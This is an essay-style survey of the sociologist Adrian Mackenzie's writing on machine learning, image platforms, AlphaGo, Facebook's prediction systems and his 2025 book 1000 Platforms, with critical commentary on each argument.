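In 2001 Javed Khan and colleagues used neural networks to pick out 96 genes in this dataset that distinguish four kinds of tumour. A year later Robert Tibshirani and colleagues needed only 43, using a method that shrinks the influence of uninformative genes. Both teams sorted the test tumours of those four kinds correctly, so neither list can be the only set of genes that distinguishes them.

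According to Klausner, Mackenzie argues that the genome becomes a stable scientific object through the combination of genetics, bioinformatics and machine learning, with their databases, methods and devices. She found the argument convincing. It continues the argument of *Transductions*, because the genome and the means of knowing it take shape together.

The argument works well for the genome as research papers present it, as a map of which differences matter for which disease. It works less well for DNA itself, which existed long before computers. The word "materializing" makes it easy to mistake a claim about the first for a claim about the second. The tumours also limit what the models can do, since researchers would have abandoned a list of genes that classified them wrongly.

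The seventh chapter, "Propagating Subject Positions", is about the people involved in machine learning. In Foucault's work, a subject position is a place someone has to occupy to speak or act with authority, such as that of the doctor. The title also plays on backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, which passes the error in the output back through the network, layer by layer, to work out how each weight should change.

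Mackenzie connects this with competitions in which people submit predictive models and a leaderboard ranks the models by their errors. The programmer and the network both adjust to the same score. The comparison suits the competitions well, though a programmer can also decide that the score measures the wrong thing, or quit.

### Does machine learning change critical thought?

Many people say that machine learning transforms knowledge. Mackenzie asked whether it also transforms critical thinking, and concluded, with qualifications, that it does.

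Mackenzie starts from Foucault's idea that knowing the conditions and rules of a practice is "a precondition to any transformation in practice". In machine learning, many of those rules are operations on data. A critic cannot find them by interpreting what people say about the technology, because machine learners, in Klausner's summary of his view, generate ideas by bringing different fields into relation and do not convey meaning in themselves. The critic therefore has to work with the operations by writing code and plotting data, and becomes a machine learner in the process. Mackenzie calls this learning "to diagram a diagrammatic domain".

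Mackenzie found many local practices in machine learning rather than one unified strategy. If it were a single strategy, understanding it might only show how little anyone could do. According to his publisher, he instead "locates places in which a sense of agency can take root".

Klumbytė illustrates this with the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new point by a majority vote among the k labelled points closest to it. In her diagram, the new point counts as a triangle when k is 3 and as a square when k is 9, so its label depends on which k somebody chooses.

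Critics can change a practice without knowing its inner rules, which makes the precondition the weakest step in the argument. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, without access to the programs' workings. The error rate was below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men but reached nearly 35 per cent for darker-skinned women in the worst program. The companies soon released better versions. The test took a carefully chosen set of faces and some counting. Knowing the inner rules is more useful for working out why an error arises and what else someone could have built.

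### Klausner's review and a later use of the book

Klausner was "deeply impressed" by Mackenzie's engagement with the technical details. She thought the book gave critics better questions to ask than the familiar ones about reductionism, transparency and lack of control, and she liked its modest tone. She also warned that large parts are hard to read, though the computer scientist Paul Dourish claimed to have finished it on a flight from Los Angeles to Sydney.

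Klausner's more serious complaint was that the book stays inside the practice it describes. She compared it with *The Network Inside Out*, in which Annelise Riles studied a network of human rights activists while taking part in it. Riles deliberately made the familiar network look strange, and Klausner wanted to know how one could do the same for machine learning. Mackenzie does ask how "divergence remains possible" when so much knowledge takes a standard form, but she found his alternatives vague.

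Klausner also replied on Mackenzie's behalf. Machine learning detaches data from the places it came from, and its methods work in much the same way on breast cancer data and pictures of cats. On a sympathetic reading, Mackenzie re-enacts this indifference to context, and the reader's sense of confinement is part of the demonstration. This reading is ingenious and may well describe the book's effect on readers, but it does not supply the missing alternatives, and a book can show that a practice is indifferent to its surroundings without sharing that indifference.

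Klumbytė's 2026 chapter takes up Mackenzie's idea of the diagram and restores some of those surroundings. She traces linear regression, which fits a line through data, to research on heredity by Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics". She argues that regression still leads people to treat difference as distance from a norm. She also links nearest neighbours to homophily, the idea that similar people associate with one another. Following the media scholar Wendy Chun, she traces that idea to research on mixed-race housing in the United States in the 1950s.

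These histories address part of Klausner's complaint, because they give critics a perspective from outside the technique. They are weaker evidence about what the techniques do today. Researchers also use regression to measure racial and sexual discrimination in pay, and Galton's opinions don't make those results wrong.

### Large language models

*Machine Learners* came out in October 2017, before today's large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, describe a shift from systems designed mainly to recognise patterns to systems that generate new content. Some of Mackenzie's claims hold up better than others after this shift.

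The ideas of vectors and functions apply to language models almost unchanged. A language model converts each token into a vector and applies a very large function to the sequence. Its developers find that function by adjusting weights to reduce errors. But an analyst no longer decides what each coordinate means, as someone did in the email example by choosing to count "free", because training sets the numbers that represent a word.

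The broad definition of a machine learner also still applies, because people write the text that models learn from, rate the models' answers and test them. Solaroli and Garzonio similarly find that recent sociology treats agency in generative AI as arising among models, data, designers, institutions and users.

Mackenzie's point about fixed categories needs more revision. The vocabulary of tokens is fixed, but nobody has to label the training text, since the next token serves as the answer. People can use the same trained model to translate a letter, write a program or sort email. In 2015 Mackenzie was explaining how techniques moved between fields, where people usually trained a new model for each job. Now the trained model itself moves between fields, along with the choices its makers built into it.

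His method is also harder to repeat now. He could learn the field from public textbooks and run its standard techniques himself. A sociologist today can download and examine an open model, but the companies with the strongest models do not publish their full training data. Training a comparable model costs far more than a university department can spend. An archaeology of these systems would have to rely more on interviews, leaks, court documents and tests run from outside the companies.

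The idea that machine learners carry no meaning in themselves has become the most awkward. Solaroli and Garzonio describe generative AI as a form of communication, designed to produce things that people can understand, and note that users easily perceive chatbots as social actors. A sociologist who studied only the operations would miss much of what people now do with the result, even if the weights mean nothing on their own. In 2015 Mackenzie observed that most real predictive systems lacked Samantha's persona, but a chatbot does have a persona, which it produces by predicting one token at a time.

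## Images and platforms: the work with Anna Munster and at the ANU

In the years around his move to the ANU, Mackenzie turned to what machine learning does with images. He worked on this with Anna Munster, an artist and media theorist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). She writes about networks and digital art, and makes video and sound installations about perception and movement with Michele Barker. According to UNSW's *Professor Anna Munster* page, she led their project "Re-imaging the Empirical", on statistical visualisation in art and science. The Australian Research Council funded it from 2017 to 2019. The two had already given a workshop in Copenhagen in 2014 on data visualisation and radical empiricism, the philosophy that Mackenzie had applied to Wi-Fi.

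### "Platform Seeing" (2019)

Their best-known joint article, *Platform Seeing* (Mackenzie and Munster, 2019), is about how seeing changes when platforms hold trillions of photographs. It begins with the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who in 1896 described matter as an "ensemble" of images. By an image he meant something like a thing as it appears, rather than a picture. He thought that every image acts on all the others, whether or not anyone is looking, and that a living body perceives by selecting the few influences that matter for what it might do next. A lizard on a sun-warmed wall, for example, picks out the ledge where it could lie.

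In Bergson's account, the ensemble comes before the observer. Mackenzie and Munster keep that order, treating a platform's photographs as an ensemble and a prediction, such as whose face is in a picture, as a temporary selection from it. The comparison is loose, because Bergson's ensemble was the entire universe and a platform has only what people photographed and uploaded. But it draws attention to the relations between pictures, which matter more in a model than any single picture.

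A user's friends look at a photo on Facebook, while the company trains its recognition models on it, sorts it into a category such as baby photos or pet photos, and offers it back to the user. Platforms first kept such pictures as an archive, but the collections have become assets because of what companies can predict from them. Mackenzie and Munster call pictures that are labelled and standardised for this purpose "plat-formatted".

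Much of the formatting happens inside the phone. In many digital cameras, a coloured mask covers the sensor, so half of the sensor's elements record green light, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Each point in the finished picture needs all three values, and the camera estimates the missing two from neighbouring elements. In a photo with 12 million points, the camera has therefore measured only a third of the 36 million colour values. A separate processor may then combine the result with readings from the phone's motion sensor to correct for a shaking hand. The picture leaves the phone at a standard size and resolution, which makes it easy to add to a collection.

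The models that learn from these collections run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small cores that work in parallel. Engineers developed them to draw video games, where a program starts with numbers and has to produce a picture many times a second. Training a neural network also takes huge numbers of simple multiplications, so the same chips suit it well. Mackenzie and Munster describe this as a reversal, because the chips now take in pictures and produce predictions. (They call the chipmaker Nvidia Taiwanese, but it is a Californian company that has most of its chips made in Taiwan.)

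They conclude that nobody is in a position to see the whole process. Some of it happens on a sensor too small to watch, and some only across databases and data centres. They call this kind of perception "invisual", meaning that it works through images but no observer sees it.

This argument is more convincing about what people can see than about what they can know. Nobody has seen the whole of a telephone network, yet engineers measure its delays and find its faults. Facebook's staff can record what a model did with a given photo and count its errors across millions of others. Outsiders can do much less, but that is partly because the company keeps its records private, which is a different problem from having no position from which to observe the platform.

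### Testing the argument on AlphaGo

Mackenzie and Munster's main example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul in 2016. Go players place black and white stones on the crossings of a grid. Silver (2016) and his DeepMind colleagues wrote that they passed the board to AlphaGo's network "as a 19 × 19 image". Mackenzie and Munster took this phrase seriously and argued that AlphaGo relied on a vast archive of images of past games and had no abstract intelligence about Go.

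AlphaGo used a convolutional network, a design that had done very well on photographs. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Suppose the image is a Go board on which 1 marks a white stone and 0 marks any other point. A filter with a weight of 1 on each of the four points next to its centre, and 0 everywhere else, counts the white stones next to that centre. If the centre holds a lone black stone and the sum is 4, White has surrounded the stone and captured it. If the sum is 3 and the fourth point is empty, Black is one move from losing it.

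The same filter works anywhere away from the edge of the board, because the rule for capture is the same everywhere. Similarly, a filter that finds the outline of a cat works anywhere in a photo, because the outline looks much the same wherever it appears. AlphaGo learned its own filters and combined many layers of them. The board is therefore an image in more than a figurative sense, even though no camera was involved.

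The claim about the archive holds up less well. It fits the program that played Lee, which DeepMind first trained on the moves of human experts. But AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, became stronger than its predecessors by playing against itself (DeepMind 2017). Mackenzie and Munster mention AlphaGo Zero, so it is odd that they didn't adjust the argument.

After the change, the input was still formatted as an image. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes it as a stack of 17 grids, each 19 × 19. Eight grids show the player's own stones at the current step and the previous seven, eight show the opponent's, and the last gives the colour to play. That makes 6,137 numbers, each 0 or 1. Mackenzie and Munster could reply that AlphaGo Zero still learned from an ensemble of positions that it had produced itself. They would then keep the word "ensemble"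 but lose much of the argument about platforms, because nobody had to upload, label or own those positions.

Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won. DeepMind extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative, shogi, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), again supplying only the rules. Because no rules determine whether an eye scan shows disease, DeepMind needed scans of real patients and specialists to interpret them for its work with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which Mackenzie and Munster also discuss. Mackenzie and Munster's argument about collections is strongest in cases like this, where a company can't generate its own examples and whoever holds the images has an advantage.

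Mackenzie and Munster's argument is weakest on another of their examples, DeepMind's model of energy use in Google's data centres. They describe it as one more case of learning from a large collection of images, but the model's inputs were sensor readings such as temperatures and pump speeds. These are images only if any set of numbers is an image, and in that case the claim that images have a special place in AI is empty.

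Language models are a bigger difficulty, since they learn mainly from text. Mackenzie and Munster wisely wrote that neural networks driven by image collections seemed only "for now" to outweigh other approaches on platforms. Since 2020, researchers have also applied some language-model methods to images. Many newer vision models cut a picture into small squares and process them as a sequence, as a language model processes words. A picture 224 pixels wide and high becomes a sequence of 196 squares, each 16 pixels across.

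The part of the argument about ensembles holds for text. Companies gather enormous amounts of writing and convert it to a standard format, and their models learn from the relations between pieces of it. Training still runs on GPUs and similar chips. People whose blog posts are in a text collection can see no more of the process than people whose holiday photos are in an image collection.

After the article, Mackenzie and Munster worked with Kynan Tan to study the images in scientific papers and made *ImageMesh*, an online interface that ran from 2021 to 2023. Their 2021 chapter "Oscilloscopes, slide-rules, and nematodes" appeared in a collection on perception as something spread among people, animals and machines. In it they argue for a "heterogenetic" perception in and of AI, meaning one with several kinds of origin. With the instruments and worms of its title, the chapter widens the earlier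 article's focus on cameras and chips, and it leaves less room for the idea that machine perception copies human sight.

### Facebook's predictions and health sensors

Mackenzie published two other works on platforms in 2019. The first, *From API to AI*, is an article about Facebook. Researchers had often explained platforms through programming with application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed sets of requests that one program can make of another, for instance to fetch a user's list of friends. Mackenzie (2019) argued that Facebook's programmers were relying more on prediction, and he traced this change to an opacity that all platforms have.

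One of Mackenzie's examples is DeepMask, a Facebook program that finds the objects in a photo and masks everything outside their outlines. He notes that it took about five days to train on one GPU and about 1.6 seconds to process an image. At that speed, one GPU could process 54,000 photos a day, and a hundred million photos a day would require about 1,850 GPUs. Facebook designed its own GPU hardware, called Big Sur, for this kind of work.

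Facebook had about 15,000 employees and 1.9 billion active users at the time, so its staff could not have looked through the photos and needed predictions to find out what was on their own platform. This is what Mackenzie means when he treats opacity as a basic problem for platforms and not just a matter of trade secrets. Publishing all of Facebook's code would not have shown anyone what was in the photos. Mackenzie's point is a good one, but it should not excuse the secrecy that companies choose. Facebook could have published DeepMask's error rates, for example, even though this would not have solved the deeper problem.

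The second work, a book about health sensors, returns to the bodies and devices of *Transductions*. In *Living Data*, Roberts, Mackenzie and Mort (2019) studied devices and services that collect data about changes in the body. A simple example is a home ovulation test, which detects a hormone that rises shortly before ovulation. The book covers fertility, stress, DNA testing and old age. Mette Kragh-Furbo, Joann Wilkinson and Theresa Atkinson also contributed to it. The questions listed in Lancaster University's *New book published* (2019) include whether such sensing gives people more control over their health, as its promoters often claim, and who profits from it.

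The researchers collected many stories of failure and disappointment, while manufacturers talk about what their devices will soon do. Most of this sensing happens outside medicine, so users often have to decide for themselves what a reading means. Roberts and colleagues still think this sensing could change bodies and lives in ways people have barely imagined. They argue that researchers should study the platform and the body together. If researchers studied only the device, they would record an ovulation test that worked perfectly as a success, even if the user was disappointed because they did not become pregnant.

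### *1000 Platforms* (2025)

Mackenzie published *1000 Platforms: Ensembles as Ontological Experiments* in April 2025. The title seems to play on *A Thousand Plateaus*, by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Mackenzie opens *Introducing 1000 Platforms* (2025) by asking whether platforms are "good to think with". The phrase comes from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who argued that people choose animals as clan emblems because they are good to think with, not because they are good to eat. Mackenzie says that platforms "bind and constrict" collective life, but he suspects that they might still make something possible. He also wants to know whether STS can help people understand how to survive on or off platforms.

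Mackenzie's method is "experimental ontology", ontology being the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what kinds of things there are. He begins with some small part or unexpected comparison, follows what it is attached to, and lets his idea of a platform change as he goes. Someone else might start with a definition, such as a company's computer system or a market with an owner, and then look for examples. An experiment here is a description tried out to see if it brings out something that the usual description misses. That is a much looser standard than a laboratory's, and it makes failure hard to recognise.

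*Introducing 1000 Platforms* names six "attachment-figures": coastal rock platforms, a Venetian tomb, Euclid's geometrical figures, banded iron formations (layered, iron-rich rocks), music stages and high-diving platforms. Mackenzie uses them to argue against the picture of a platform as flat and raised above the world. A coastal rock platform, for instance, has an edge that moves with the tide and is full of living things, and he thinks the boundaries of digital platforms are hard to locate too.

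His technical starting points, which include plugs, chips and hashing, are just as modest. Hashing turns an item of data into a number that a computer can use to decide where to store it. Suppose a company has 16 storage machines, numbered 0 to 15. A simple scheme divides each user's number by 16 and uses the remainder, so user 48,213 goes to machine 5. If the company adds a seventeenth machine and divides by 17, that user moves to machine 1, and about 94 per cent of all users have to move. Engineers have invented better schemes to avoid this. The example shows how an apparently trivial operation leads to the buildings, cables and electricity that a growing platform needs, which a definition of platforms as markets would leave out.

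Mackenzie also uses scenes from fieldwork. *Embedding and Embodying* (Mackenzie, 2025) describes a meeting at a Lake District hotel in February 2016, where a BBC designer presented the micro:bit, a £10 computer intended for every 11-year-old in Britain. The designer hoped to recover the excitement of the BBC Micro, the home computer that many British people had learned to program in the 1980s. Mackenzie notices the hotel's soft carpets and fresh baking as well as the device. The scene shows how much hope people had attached to the micro:bit before the children received it.

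### Images, and models of the Earth

The chapter on images in *Shading* (Mackenzie, 2025) returns to the subject of "Platform Seeing" from a different direction. Mackenzie had just written about the edges of platforms, such as the interfaces through which a company controls access. He asks what would follow if these edges were not the most important way into platforms, and proposes starting with light and images. He expects images to lead back to particular places and bodies, partly because people put so much skill and money into them.

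Mackenzie takes this problem from Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, who worried that people were being disoriented both by climate change, which was altering the ground they lived on, and by digital infrastructure, which was altering how they wrote and pictured things. Latour thought they lacked the "right bodily apparatus" to cope. Mackenzie accepts the point about the body, but he does not think the main problem is that digital systems have broken with older ways of recording speech and images.

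In 2019 he and Munster stressed collections too large for anyone to see, whereas he now asks how "even one thing" became an image. This is probably the better question for research because a researcher could answer it by following one photo from the street where a person took it, through the colours the phone estimated, to the label a paid worker gave it. Such a study would show who did what to the picture, though it would give no view of the whole.

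The Venetian tomb comes just before this chapter. It belongs to Doge Giovanni Pesaro, a seventeenth-century ruler of Venice, and stands in the city's Frari church. Huge statues of Black men in torn clothes hold up the level where the marble doge sits. The monument suits a book about how polished surfaces hide work, although its sculptors put the bearers where every visitor would see them, while most platforms keep the people who label their images out of sight.

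A later chapter deals with Earth system models, the large programs that scientists use to simulate the climate. These usually have separate components for the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land, which exchange values at set intervals. The atmosphere component might supply wind and rainfall, for example, and receive the sea surface temperature. In *Alignments and Earth*, Mackenzie (2025) is less interested in how well the models describe the planet than in how they arrange relations in an ensemble.

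Mackenzie relies on Simondon's distinction between a machine and an ensemble. In Simondon's example of an air-cooled engine, the ribs do two jobs at once, so removing them affects both. An ensemble limits how far its members depend on one another and keeps what Simondon called a "margin of indetermination", some openness in how they can combine. As software, Earth system models fit the description of an ensemble quite well, because a team can replace the ocean component and keep the atmosphere as long as the two still exchange the right values.

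The comparison fits the climate itself less well. Winds over the Pacific move warm water, and the warm water changes the winds, which is how El Niño develops. Scientists connect the components to reproduce this mutual dependence. Mackenzie can answer that he is writing about the programs and not the planet, but a reader who wants to know why the programs are connected as they are also has to understand the climate. Climate scientists also use "ensemble" in their own sense, for a set of simulations that start from slightly different conditions.

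The chapter's title includes the word "alignments", which Mackenzie uses elsewhere in the book for the way devices, numbers and sensors come to work together on a platform. The title does not refer to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### The closing chapter and the question of controversy

At the end of the book, Mackenzie hopes for platforms that are less authoritative, less intrusive and more "seamful", meaning that people can see the joins. In *Implications*, Mackenzie (2025) finds support in Deleuze, who thought that ideas could begin from inessential points. Mackenzie also raises the most serious objection to his own method, which is that experiments with plugs and chips seem to avoid "central problems and controversies that affect all of us", and from which many people suffer greatly.

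His answer, as *Implications* summarises it, is to give up grand theories of platforms and study particular practices and devices, including how they distribute power and why people find it hard to leave. This works well for some problems. A parent may stay on a messaging service because the school's parents organise everything there, which a chart of the company's ownership would not show. But a general argument about market power led the European Union to make the largest messaging services open up to smaller rivals. The EU did not need to know about the school to make this rule, which could help the parent leave.

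Mackenzie had dealt with two of the controversies more directly a few months earlier, in an encyclopedia entry of October 2024, *Digital platforms* (Mackenzie, 2024). He suggests that algorithmic bias and disputes over data sovereignty (who has the right to control data about a people or a country) can be understood as effects of how platforms produce knowledge. Suppose a platform shows a job advert to 900 men and 100 women, and 5 per cent of each group click on it. It records 45 clicks from men and 5 from women. If its programmers rank audiences by number of clicks, the platform will show the advert to even more men, although the women were just as interested.

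This bias comes from what the programmers chose to count, and they could remove it by dividing clicks by views. Mackenzie studies how people make and repair platforms, which is a good way to find such mistakes. Data sovereignty is harder to treat this way, because a community may object to a company holding its records even when the company has counted everything correctly.
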